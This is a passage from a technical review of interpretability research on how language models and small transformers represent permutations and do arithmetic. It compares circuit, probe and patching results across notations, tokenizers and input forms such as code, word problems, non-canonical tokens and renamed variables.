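| Shortest list of swaps | s₂ s₁ s₄ | Number of pairs in the wrong order (3) |
| Pair of number tables | 1 2 4 / 3 5 and 1 3 4 / 2 5 | Length of the longest increasing subsequence (3) |

In the list of swaps, s₂ exchanges 2 and 3, s₁ exchanges 1 and 2, and s₄ exchanges 4 and 5. The shortest such list has one swap for each pair the permutation puts in the wrong order, here 3 before 1, 3 before 2 and 5 before 4. The number tables come from the Robinson–Schensted–Knuth algorithm, and the first row of each is as long as the permutation's longest increasing subsequence.

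For many tasks, PermuFormer generates an intermediate result before its answer. Kvinge used linear probes to find out when the answer could be predicted from the model's activations. With cycle notation, the probes could predict the number of cycles as soon as PermuFormer had processed the question. With the other notations, they could do so only much later, after it had begun generating output. With the number tables, the probes could predict the longest increasing subsequence early. PermuFormer seems to use what each notation shows directly instead of always starting with the same calculation.

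This doesn't contradict the convergence that Scullen and colleagues found, because the probes show when an answer becomes readable, and two notations could lead to the same computation at different times.

Kvinge also compared activations across notations using centred kernel alignment. This score is 1 if two sets of activations arrange the same examples in the same way, apart from rotation and scale. When the task was determining whether one permutation comes before another in a particular ordering, the scores between one-line notation and every other notation were close to 1. When the task was multiplying a permutation by a swap of neighbouring elements, the scores were below 0.5. Kvinge concludes that PermuFormer does not use a single internal representation of permutations in every task, and conjectures that it aligns the notations for some tasks and keeps them separate for others.

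The difference may come partly from how the answers are written. The comparison task has the same yes-or-no answer in every notation, but the product of two permutations is a permutation, which PermuFormer has to output in a particular notation. Kvinge measured the activations just after the first output token, when the network was already computing the rest of its answer. Low scores could reflect different output notations as well as different ways of multiplying. Repeating the measurements with one fixed output notation would separate these two effects.

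The probes could predict the number of pairs in the wrong order before PermuFormer wrote anything, but they could predict whether that number was odd or even only once the model was writing its intermediate result. This is puzzling because the number determines its parity. Kvinge suggests that parity may be harder for a transformer to learn, or that the early activations encode it nonlinearly.

Another, simpler explanation is that predicting parity requires a much more precise count than scoring well on explained variance. In random permutations of nine elements, the number of pairs in the wrong order has a variance of 23. A probe whose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 would explain 96 per cent of that variance, but its rounded predictions would have the right parity barely more than half the time.

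Training on many notations did make PermuFormer's accuracy less dependent on which notation was used. Kvinge trained it further on a new three-valued statistic based on four-element patterns. The further-trained model reached 95.4 per cent accuracy with one-line notation and 85.2 per cent with cycle notation. The same architecture trained from scratch reached 98.9 and 55.2 per cent, respectively.

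### Four accounts of addition in language models

With large language models, researchers mostly study existing models, each with its own tokenizer. They have proposed at least four accounts of how these models do arithmetic:

| Account | Main models | Number tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A bag of heuristics | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B, GPT-J | Whole-number |
| Rotation on a helix | GPT-J | Whole-number |
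| A rough path and an exact path | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not published |
| Digit-position circuits | Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B | Whole-number |
| Digit-position circuits | Gemma 2 9B | Digit-wise |

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) used only problems in which both numbers and the answer were single tokens. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy information about the numbers and the operator to the equals sign. The MLPs in the second half of the network then produce the answer at that position.

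Individual neurons in these MLPs respond to simple patterns. For 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron responds to results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the number tokens in that range. Other neurons respond to properties such as an even first number. Each has only a small effect on the score for 158, but together they can make it the highest.

About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to preserve most of the model's arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of these neurons to a pattern they had defined. When they switched off the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 points from about 95 per cent. The model could still solve many of these problems, partly because several patterns apply to each one.

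The evidence covers only models that read a number such as 226 as one token and write an answer such as 158 in one pass, although the paper's title suggests that language models in general do arithmetic without algorithms. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that the methods people use depend on splitting numbers into digits, and that a model with digit-wise tokens might work differently.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* proposes a more unified procedure, in which each number is represented by its position on a line and several circles that together form a generalized helix. In this account, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine the helices for a and b into one for a + b, and later layers use it to produce the answer. At some layers, the nine-parameter helix fits the activations better than the 27 directions in which they vary most.

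The paper calls this procedure the clock algorithm. However, finding a helix for the sum doesn't show how the model computed it, since small networks can also compute a sum from circles by the pizza method. The six-digit addition experiment in *Convergent Evolution* suggests that the circles may also depend on the tokenizer.

The two-path account comes from Jack Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which *Modular Arithmetic* summarizes. One path estimates the size of the answer, and the other works out its last digit exactly. For 347 + 231, if the first path puts the answer between 573 and 582 and the second gives a last digit of 8, the answer must be 578.

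These accounts can overlap. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 could be one of the heuristics, read a circle with period 10, and belong to the exact path. But overlap among models with whole-number tokens is weak evidence about whether digit-wise models add the same way.

### Swapping one digit of an answer

*Modular Arithmetic* is one of the few papers to compare whole-number and digit-wise models. Using three-digit sums without carries, it first looks for MLP neurons whose activations depend on a single column of the sum. The sums 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211, for example, all have 7 + 1 in the units column. A neuron that responds similarly to all three but differently to other pairs of units digits is a candidate for the units circuit.

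The team then copied the activations of one candidate circuit from one sum into another. In their example, the model was computing 347 + 231 = 578, but its units neurons were given their activations from 261 + 512 = 773. The model output 573, which has the units digit of the second answer and the other digits of the first. Because 573 is not the answer to either sum, the intervention can't have just copied a complete answer.

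The table shows how often such a swap in an addition problem changed the model's answer to the intended one, which differs from the original answer only in the target digit. Each figure comes from 200 pairs of sums.

| Model | Units (%) | Tens (%) | Hundreds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51 | 33 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 24 | 15 | 33.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44 | 54 | 51.5 |

The swaps often failed, especially in the larger Llama model. The table uses the best of seven thresholds for selecting neurons. The effects were still fairly specific. On average, each swap raised the probability of the intended answer more than twice as much as it raised the probability of any other mixture of the two answers.

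A model that combined a rough estimate with an exact last digit wouldn't need a separate circuit for the tens, so the tens column helps to distinguish that account from this one. In both Llama models, the tens swaps worked least often, but in OLMo they worked slightly more often than the other swaps. OLMo therefore provides better evidence for three separate circuits.

Carries seem to use parts of the network outside the units circuit. Replacing the units activations for 347 + 231 with those for 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, shifted the answer much more towards 572, which has the new units digit but no carry, than towards 582, which has both.

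The circuits are also very large. In Llama 3 8B, about 60 per cent of the MLP neurons in each layer examined belonged to one of them. Nikankin and colleagues needed only 1.5 per cent to preserve most of the model's arithmetic, but they selected neurons by different criteria. A neuron can vary with the units digits without much affecting the answer.

The heuristics may be parts of the digit circuits. The team found that one of the neurons most sensitive to the hundreds column responds to results from 900 to 999, and that one of those most sensitive to the units column responds to even results. The check was small and qualitative, but it suggests that a bag of heuristics can have more structure than the name implies.

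### What the digit-wise model showed

According to the abstract of *Modular Arithmetic*, digit-position circuits exist regardless of tokenization. In a later paper, Baeumel and colleagues say the same study found three such circuits in whole-number models but only one in digit-wise models. The detailed results for Gemma 2 9B, the only digit-wise model in the study, fall between these two descriptions.

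After reading 347 + 231 =, Gemma only has to write the 5. The team analysed the layers after information about both numbers had reached the equals sign. They found the following neurons there:

- **Hundreds:** 70 to 90 per cent of the MLP neurons in each layer, on average, all the way to the last layer.
- **Tens:** a large group in layers 28 to 31, which then shrank drastically.
- **Units:** none.

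The tens neurons may detect whether the ones column produces a carry. This would fit the finding by Baeumel and colleagues that language models use a one-column lookahead when they add.

Swapping the hundreds neurons almost always produced the hundreds digit of the other sum. But the swap replaced most of the MLP activations in the affected layers while Gemma was producing a single digit, and the team calls the test somewhat trivial. The result is much weaker evidence for a specialized circuit than the answer 573 in a whole-number model.

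The later description fits these results better. Gemma has one dominant circuit for the digit it is about to write and a short-lived response to the next column. The abstract is right only in the weaker sense that Gemma also has neurons that respond to particular columns. Gemma doesn't have the three parallel circuits that the team found in Llama and OLMo.

However, the analysis covers only the first of Gemma's three forward passes. After the 5, Gemma still has to generate the 7 and the 8. If the same neurons handle all three digits, Gemma has one circuit that it reuses for every column. If different neurons handle each digit, it has three circuits that work at different times, which would make it more similar to Llama than the later description suggests. Repeating the analysis on the prompts "347 + 231 = 5" and "347 + 231 = 57" would show which is true.

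Even then, testing one digit-wise model wouldn't be enough to show that tokenization causes the difference, because Gemma also differs from Llama and OLMo in architecture and training data.

Attention seems to play a larger role in Mistral 7B, another digit-wise model. *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* (2025) describes attention heads that process carries of different lengths. Intervening on the model raised its accuracy on 20-digit addition from 2 to 38 per cent. In the whole-number models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, attention mainly moves the numbers to the position where the MLPs do the arithmetic. Digit-wise tokens could explain the difference, because the model has to collect digits from many positions. But the length of the numbers could also explain it, since those given to Mistral were much longer, and too long for any whole-number model to fit into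 single tokens.

### How prompt order affects a probe

Prompt order can help explain why a circuit doesn't use a quantity that a probe can decode. Darade and Thorat trained networks to find the digit at position D of a number N in base B. Probes could decode the quotient from the textbook method at D's token, but the output positions took only D from that token.

Further tests showed that most of this information moves early. Blocking the output positions' attention to D's token in the first two layers cut accuracy from 99.8 to 73.1 per cent. Blocking it only in the other eight layers cut accuracy to 91.0 per cent. The probes recovered the quotient most accurately after the third layer, too late for attention in the first three layers to carry it.

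Training also did fairly little to make the quotient readable. At D's token, training closed at most about a third of the gap between an untrained network's probe score and a perfect score.

The training prompts may explain why the networks don't rely on the quotient. Each prompt had three labelled parts, N, B and D, and Darade and Thorat shuffled them into all six possible orders during training. D's token can hold the quotient only if N and B both come before it, which is true in two of the six orders. A circuit that took the quotient from D's token would fail in the other four, while one that takes only D from that token works in all six.

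The probes could find the quotient there because D came last in the prompts that Darade and Thorat analysed. A network trained with D always last might learn to pass the quotient on after all. Training such a network would test this explanation and show whether the circuit they found depends on the variety of prompt orders in training.

### What a circuit claim should state

Baeumel and colleagues recommend that claims about a model's internal representations be accompanied by a description of the output tokens it learned to produce. The results for Gemma and for the base-conversion networks suggest also specifying the order of the prompt and the forward pass in which the researchers measured the circuit. The range of numbers matters too, because a model may write 578 as one token but a longer answer as several.

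The claim should also state what kind of evidence supports it. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, distinguishes four findings about an attention head:

1. Removing it damages the model's answers.
2. A probe can read task information from its activations.
3. Restoring its activations in the same prompt repairs the damage.
4. Copying its activations into another prompt makes the model carry out the original computation there.

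A head can matter for arithmetic without specifying which operation to perform. In Qwen2.5 7B, removing a small group of heads damaged answers to questions about adding and subtracting times. Restoring the most important head's activations within the question repaired 82 per cent of the damage. Quirke then copied that head's activations from an addition question into a subtraction question. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but copying them from another subtraction question raised it by 1.34. The head therefore carried general information from the prompt, not an instruction to add.

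Quirke also studied Llama 3 8B, which has whole-number tokens, and Mistral 7B, which has digit-wise tokens like Qwen. The full set of controls covered about half of the combinations of model and problem type, and no head clearly transferred its computation in any of them. The method did detect some internal states known to transfer, but Quirke notes that the negative result doesn't rule out transferable states elsewhere in the models. If a head can't transfer a computation between two prompts in the same encoding, there is little reason to expect the same mechanism in another encoding.

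The subtitle of *Modular Arithmetic*, "Language Models Solve Math Digit by Digit", is less precise than its results. In Llama 3 8B, which reads and writes numbers of up to three digits as single tokens, copying groups of MLP activations at the equals sign changed only the intended digit in 33 to 68.5 per cent of tests. The tests were additions of two three-digit numbers without carries, each following one worked example. Gemma needs a separate claim, limited to the first digit it writes.

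## Whether behaviour transfers between equivalent inputs

A trained model may compute 12 × 30 correctly in a line of code but get it wrong in a story about 12 boxes with 30 pencils each. The model's weights are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the form of the input.

Such a failure has three main explanations. The model may have a separate circuit for each form, one worse than the other. It may have a shared circuit that gets the wrong numbers or the wrong operation from the layers that process the text. Or it may have been trained on too little text in the failing form. The third explanation is compatible with the other two, because too little training could produce a weak separate circuit or bad input to a shared one. Patching helps to distinguish a shared circuit from separate ones, and worked examples or further training in the failing form can show whether the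 model had too little training on it.

### One calculation as symbols, code and a story

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested three Llama 3 models on the same calculations written as plain symbols, Python code and word problems. Every number was a single token, and the models had to answer immediately, without worked examples. The table shows their accuracy on the same 2,520 multiplications.

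| Model | Symbols (%) | Code (%) | Word problem (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.0 | 73.3 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.0 | 90.3 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.4 | 96.9 | 65.3 |

All three models did best on code. The largest solved 2,442 multiplications as code but only 1,645 as word problems, so it failed on at least 797 word problems whose multiplication it solved as code.

To see whether the three forms share neurons, the team ranked the MLP neurons in the upper half of the largest model by their effect on the answer, separately for each form, at the last token before the answer. They kept the neurons that ranked high in all three forms, which left 784 for addition, about 49 per layer. They then replaced the activity of all the other MLP neurons in these layers with averages. For addition and subtraction, a fairly small shared set was enough to keep the right answer's score close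 to normal. Multiplication and division needed larger sets. Averaging out only the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance, while averaging out equally many random ones had little effect.

Naganna and colleagues next collected calculations that a model solved as code or as a word problem but failed as plain symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Using a set drawn from the top 50 or so neurons per layer, this repaired more than 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 per cent of the multiplications. For division, copying from word problems repaired about 90 per cent, while copying from code gave less consistent results. Copying random neurons repaired almost nothing. The team concludes that the forms share a circuit and that most failures come from differences in its activation state.

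The patching doesn't fully support this conclusion. The patch covered layers 16 to 31, and from layer 19 onward a linear probe could read the answer at the last token more than half the time in all three forms. The copied neurons therefore probably carried much of the answer from a run in which the model had already computed it. Copying them would repair the failures just as well even if the model had separate multiplication circuits for code and symbols that passed their results to the same output neurons. The patch also overwrites the neurons' activity, so it doesn't test whether they would respond correctly if they received the right numbers.

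The two runs have the same answer, unlike those in the digit-swapping experiments of *Modular Arithmetic*, so the patch may have copied a complete answer. A stricter test would copy only the two numbers and the operation into the failed run and check whether the model's neurons then produce the answer.

Naganna and colleagues also present repairs only for prompts in plain symbols, although the two larger models did worst at multiplication in word problems. Some of the failures may not be arithmetic errors. A model given only "12 + 30 =" may continue with something other than a number, and copying in neurons that promote number tokens would repair that too.

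The shared neurons don't always implement the same heuristic in all three forms. The team classified them using the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues had described. In the largest model, 53.9 per cent of the addition neurons got the same classification in all three forms, compared with 20 to 25 per cent for the other operations. The average was 30.6 per cent, well above the 1 to 5 per cent expected by chance. In the smallest model, the average was about 17 per cent.

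Partial agreement is higher, at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. For multiplication it is 0.76, but randomly shuffling the labels still gives 0.57. The neurons clearly overlap, but many respond to somewhat different properties in different input forms.

### How the numbers reach the last token

Naganna and colleagues left attention and the lower layers intact, so they didn't test how the numbers in each form reach the shared neurons. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) had studied this in Llama 3 8B in *All for One*, by removing as much communication between tokens as the model could do without.

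The experiment started with sums of three numbers, such as 42 + 20 + 15. Up to layer 14, each token's activations were replaced with an average over prompts that had the same token there but different numbers elsewhere, so no token could carry information about the numbers at other positions. In layers 15 and 16, the last token could attend to all the others, and after that only to itself and the marker at the start of the text. This reduced model still solved 99.5 per cent of the sums that the full model had solved.

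The team then tried the same route on two numbers in other forms. The last two columns show how many of the full model's correct answers the reduced model kept.

| Form | Example | Full model, addition (%) | Kept, addition (%) | Kept, subtraction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 12+30= | 96.2 | 85.4 | 98.7 |
| Statement | The sum of 12 and 30 is | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Question | What is the sum of 12 and 30? | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
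| Instruction | If you add 12 to 30, you will get | 99.9 | 99.5 | 90.5 |
| Word problem | John has 12 cookies. Jane has 30 cookies. Together they have | 99.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Python | `a = 12; b = 30; print(a + b)` | 99.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

The full model solves nearly all the word problems and programs, so it must use connections there that the reduced model lacks. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that these forms need additional components for understanding language and code. But the reduced model may be missing only the link between a number and a later word. If the averages preserve the fixed wording of each prompt, as they do for plain sums, the reduced model still has the information that "together" calls for addition. In the Python example, the full model could copy 12 to the second "a" in an early layer and retrieve it from there later, but in the reduced model that token holds only an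 average.

The two studies are compatible if different forms reach many of the same late neurons by different routes. Whether circuits are shared or separate would then depend on the layer. But both studies used models that encode each number as a single token, and Mamidanna and colleagues say their method would need to be extended to handle models that split numbers into digits.

### New names and reworded amounts

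Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, made smaller changes to longer problems. They either changed people's names or reworded amounts, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars", in 677 school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The table shows how often a model solved the original but missed the new version. For 60 of these failures per model, they also restored the original activations at the tokens that differed, one layer at a time.

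| Model | Failures with new names (%) | Failures with reworded amounts (%) | Repaired by patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.3 | 63.1 | 3 of 60 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5 | 43.8 | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.2 | 39.6 | 0 of 60 |

Han and colleagues conclude that Llama's failures pass through a narrow part of the network, while those of the other two models are spread out. Llama is also the only one of the three with whole-number tokens. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show whether the tokenizer matters.

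A successful repair doesn't show that the repaired part caused the failure, because cruder changes can also correct the answer. When the team deleted the output of one MLP layer at a time, at least one deletion corrected the answer in 46 of Llama's 60 failures, 29 of Qwen's and 21 of Mistral's. In those cases, the model was probably already close to the right answer.

### The same text in unusual tokens

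A tokenizer normally splits a string in only one way, but its vocabulary allows others. If "cat" is a token, the model could also receive the word as "c" and "at". This changes the encoding without changing the text.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested instruction-tuned models on 20 English benchmarks, splitting the text at random or into single characters. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the experiment with six benchmarks in 27 languages. The table shows how much of its usual performance each model kept.

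| Study | Model | Random cuts (%) | Single characters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| Zheng and colleagues | OLMo 2 7B | 73.1 | 62.0 |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Gemma 3 12B | 90.1 | 79.1 |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Qwen3 8B | 88.6 | 83.9 |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 59.0 |

Both studies tested Llama 3.1, which kept much less of its performance in the multilingual one. The benchmarks differ, so language may not explain the whole gap. But Ghosh and Jyothi also found that models were more sensitive in languages whose words the tokenizer normally splits into more pieces. Further training on text split in varied ways reduced the sensitivity, and training on English alone helped in other languages too. This suggests that a lack of such training is a major cause of the sensitivity.

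A model can even perform better with an unfamiliar tokenization than with its usual one. When Zheng and colleagues split numbers into tokens from the right instead of the left, Llama 3.1's accuracy on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5 to 70.2 per cent. The benefit of aligned digits evidently outweighed the harm from the unfamiliar tokenization.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, studied how models read text split into single characters. At each layer, they checked whether the activations resembled the vectors of the tokens the text would normally have. In Gemma 2 9B, they recovered more than 95 per cent of these tokens, mostly in early layers. When they removed the recovered tokens' directions from the activations, accuracy dropped sharply if the removal began in early layers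 but hardly at all if it began in late ones. Blocking attention between the characters of a word in the first five layers also made its usual token harder to recover. The models apparently rebuild something like the normal tokens and then process them as usual, which fits the shared-circuit explanation.

This doesn't explain why some models cope better than others. On a set of easy science questions, Qwen2.5 7B lost only 2.3 points when given single characters, although Yang and colleagues could recover only 54 per cent of its usual tokens. Llama 3.2 3B lost 35.8 points, even though they could recover 70 per cent. Most of Llama's recovery came in later layers, perhaps too late to help, but they found no single architectural feature that accounts for the differences between model families.

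In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) measured how far splitting text into tokens in unusual ways shifted the last token's activations as OLMo 2 7B trained. The shift shrank in most layers but never disappeared, and it grew in the last layer. The remaining difference affects the model's answers. After instruction tuning, the model solved some programming problems only when the prompt was split unusually, but unusual splits also made some easy problems harder.

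Zheng and colleagues report that models without instruction tuning do much worse. When a question is split into single-character tokens, these models reply with text such as "I aam glade tio hear", which often still relates to the question. Zheng and colleagues think the models treat the unusual tokens as misspellings and imitate them. If so, the models fail at writing the answer rather than at reading the question.

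Models can also write an ordinary word in unusual tokens. The 2026 paper *Say Anything but This* asked models to replace marked words with alternatives and found cases where a model wrote the same word again in different tokens.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added several kinds of spelling error to prompts. Errors typical of scanned text split words into the most pieces but barely affected accuracy, because the pieces followed familiar patterns. Only typos that produced unfamiliar pieces substantially reduced accuracy on GSM8K. Spelling errors change the text as well as the tokens, so this is indirect evidence about how models handle unusual tokenizations of the same text.

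### Other ways to write a number

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models which of two numbers was larger, such as 5.7 × 10² or 580. The models were always right when both numbers were in the same notation. With mixed notation, seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters got 50 to 70 per cent right, where guessing would give 50. GPT-4.1 got 94.2 per cent.

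Linear probes on the open models' activations identified the larger number 93.5 to 98.9 per cent of the time, so the activations contained the necessary information, but the models often didn't use it in their answers. Further training on such comparisons raised the models' average accuracy from 57.3 to 91.6 per cent. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from too little training on this kind of question.

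A probe can find a direction that works for two notations even though much of the representation differs, which makes it easy to overestimate what the notations share. In Mistral 7B, a single probe trained on both ordinary numbers and scientific notation predicted the numbers' sizes almost perfectly. A probe trained only on ordinary numbers explained 56 per cent of the variation for scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation explained 34 per cent for ordinary numbers.

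Reddy and colleagues gave four large models 336 calculations in 20 other digit scripts, such as Devanagari, where 1729 is १७२९. Accuracy was 66 to 87 per cent lower than with the usual digits, depending on the model. GPT-4o translated every test number correctly in 16 of the 20 scripts, but it didn't reliably combine this ability with its ability to do arithmetic. Naming the script in the prompt made no noticeable difference, while a list matching each digit to its usual counterpart helped the most. Models also did worse with scripts that needed more tokens per digit.

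There is less evidence on number words. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) compared forms such as "24" and "twenty-four" in embedding models, which turn text into vectors. Most models did slightly better with words, but accuracy was low with both forms. These models don't write answers, so the result may not apply to arithmetic in language models.

An unfamiliar base is harder because familiar digits take on new values. In base 7, 66 + 50 = 146, which is 48 + 35 = 83 in decimal. Sample answers in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) include two correct methods, either adding directly in base 7 or converting to decimal and back. One wrong answer was 116, the decimal sum of 66 and 50. A few samples can't show how common each method is. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) uses a better design for comparing bases, with 50 problems for each operation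 and number length in bases 7 and 10, and 32 attempts at each problem.

### Renamed variables

Repeated attempts matter because a model may solve a problem once and then fail on the identical problem. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, renamed the variables in 1,051 problems from the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students. The new names were descriptive, unrelated or misleading, or were random strings of letters. Even the most harmful kind of name lowered accuracy by a median of only 2.1 percentage points across 18 models.

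Results on individual problems changed far more. The median model missed about 40 per cent of the problems it had solved with the original names. A model that originally solved half of all problems would lose 20 points of accuracy this way. If its overall accuracy fell by only 2 points, it must have gained 18 points on problems it had missed before. Renaming is unlikely to make so many problems easier, and each model attempted each version only once, so much of the change is probably chance. Han and colleagues' figures may be similarly affected, since they count only changes from right to wrong.

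Hao and colleagues then retested four models on problems they had solved before the renaming but failed after it. The models solved 90 problems only when the prompt included the start of an expert solution, and 28 only when it didn't. Including the start of a model's own earlier solution, with the new names filled in, made no clear difference. If the models had failed mainly because they lost track of what the names stood for, their own solutions should have helped too. The expert solutions more likely helped by suggesting an approach.

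Renaming has larger effects in program code. *When Names Disappear* (2025) replaced informative names with meaningless ones and asked models to predict a program's output. Accuracy fell by double digits for nearly all the models, and some drops exceeded 20 to 30 per cent. *Names Don't Matter* cites losses of up to 70 per cent on coding tasks after several kinds of change that preserve a program's meaning, including renaming.

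Some of these losses come from memorization. When the correct output of a familiar program had changed, models sometimes still gave the old one. They did this much less with meaningless names, often not at all, so the original names seem to have prompted memorized answers. In such cases, a failure after renaming doesn't mean a procedure failed to transfer, because the model may never have used one. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) also warns that behavioural results after renaming don't identify the internal mechanism.

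### What a pass in one form implies for another

When a model solves a problem written in one form, this shows that it can get from that form to the right answer, whether by calculation or from memory. How much this implies about another form depends partly on which form is harder. Llama 3 8B solved 2,442 multiplications written as code and 1,645 written as word problems, so it can have solved at most 67 per cent of the first group in both forms. Inferring success on code from success on word problems is much safer. The model failed on only 78 multiplications as code, so it must have solved at least 95 per cent of the second group in both forms.

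These bounds require accuracy figures for both forms. Without those figures, a shared circuit is only limited evidence that a model that passes a test in one form will pass it in the other, because the model also has to read the second form correctly. A fault in the shared neurons is more likely to carry over, since it should affect every form that depends on them.

The results for other digit scripts show that testing reading and calculation separately isn't enough either. Training on one form may not fix the problem, since models with extra training on graph problems became more sensitive to how the graph was written.

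Average accuracy can transfer between equivalent inputs much better than success on individual problems. When variables in the Putnam problems were renamed, most models' average accuracy changed little, but many individual results changed. To measure transfer on individual problems, researchers need to test the model on the same problems in both forms and run the original form more than once. Only a difference between forms that is larger than the variation between those repeated runs is evidence that the form matters.
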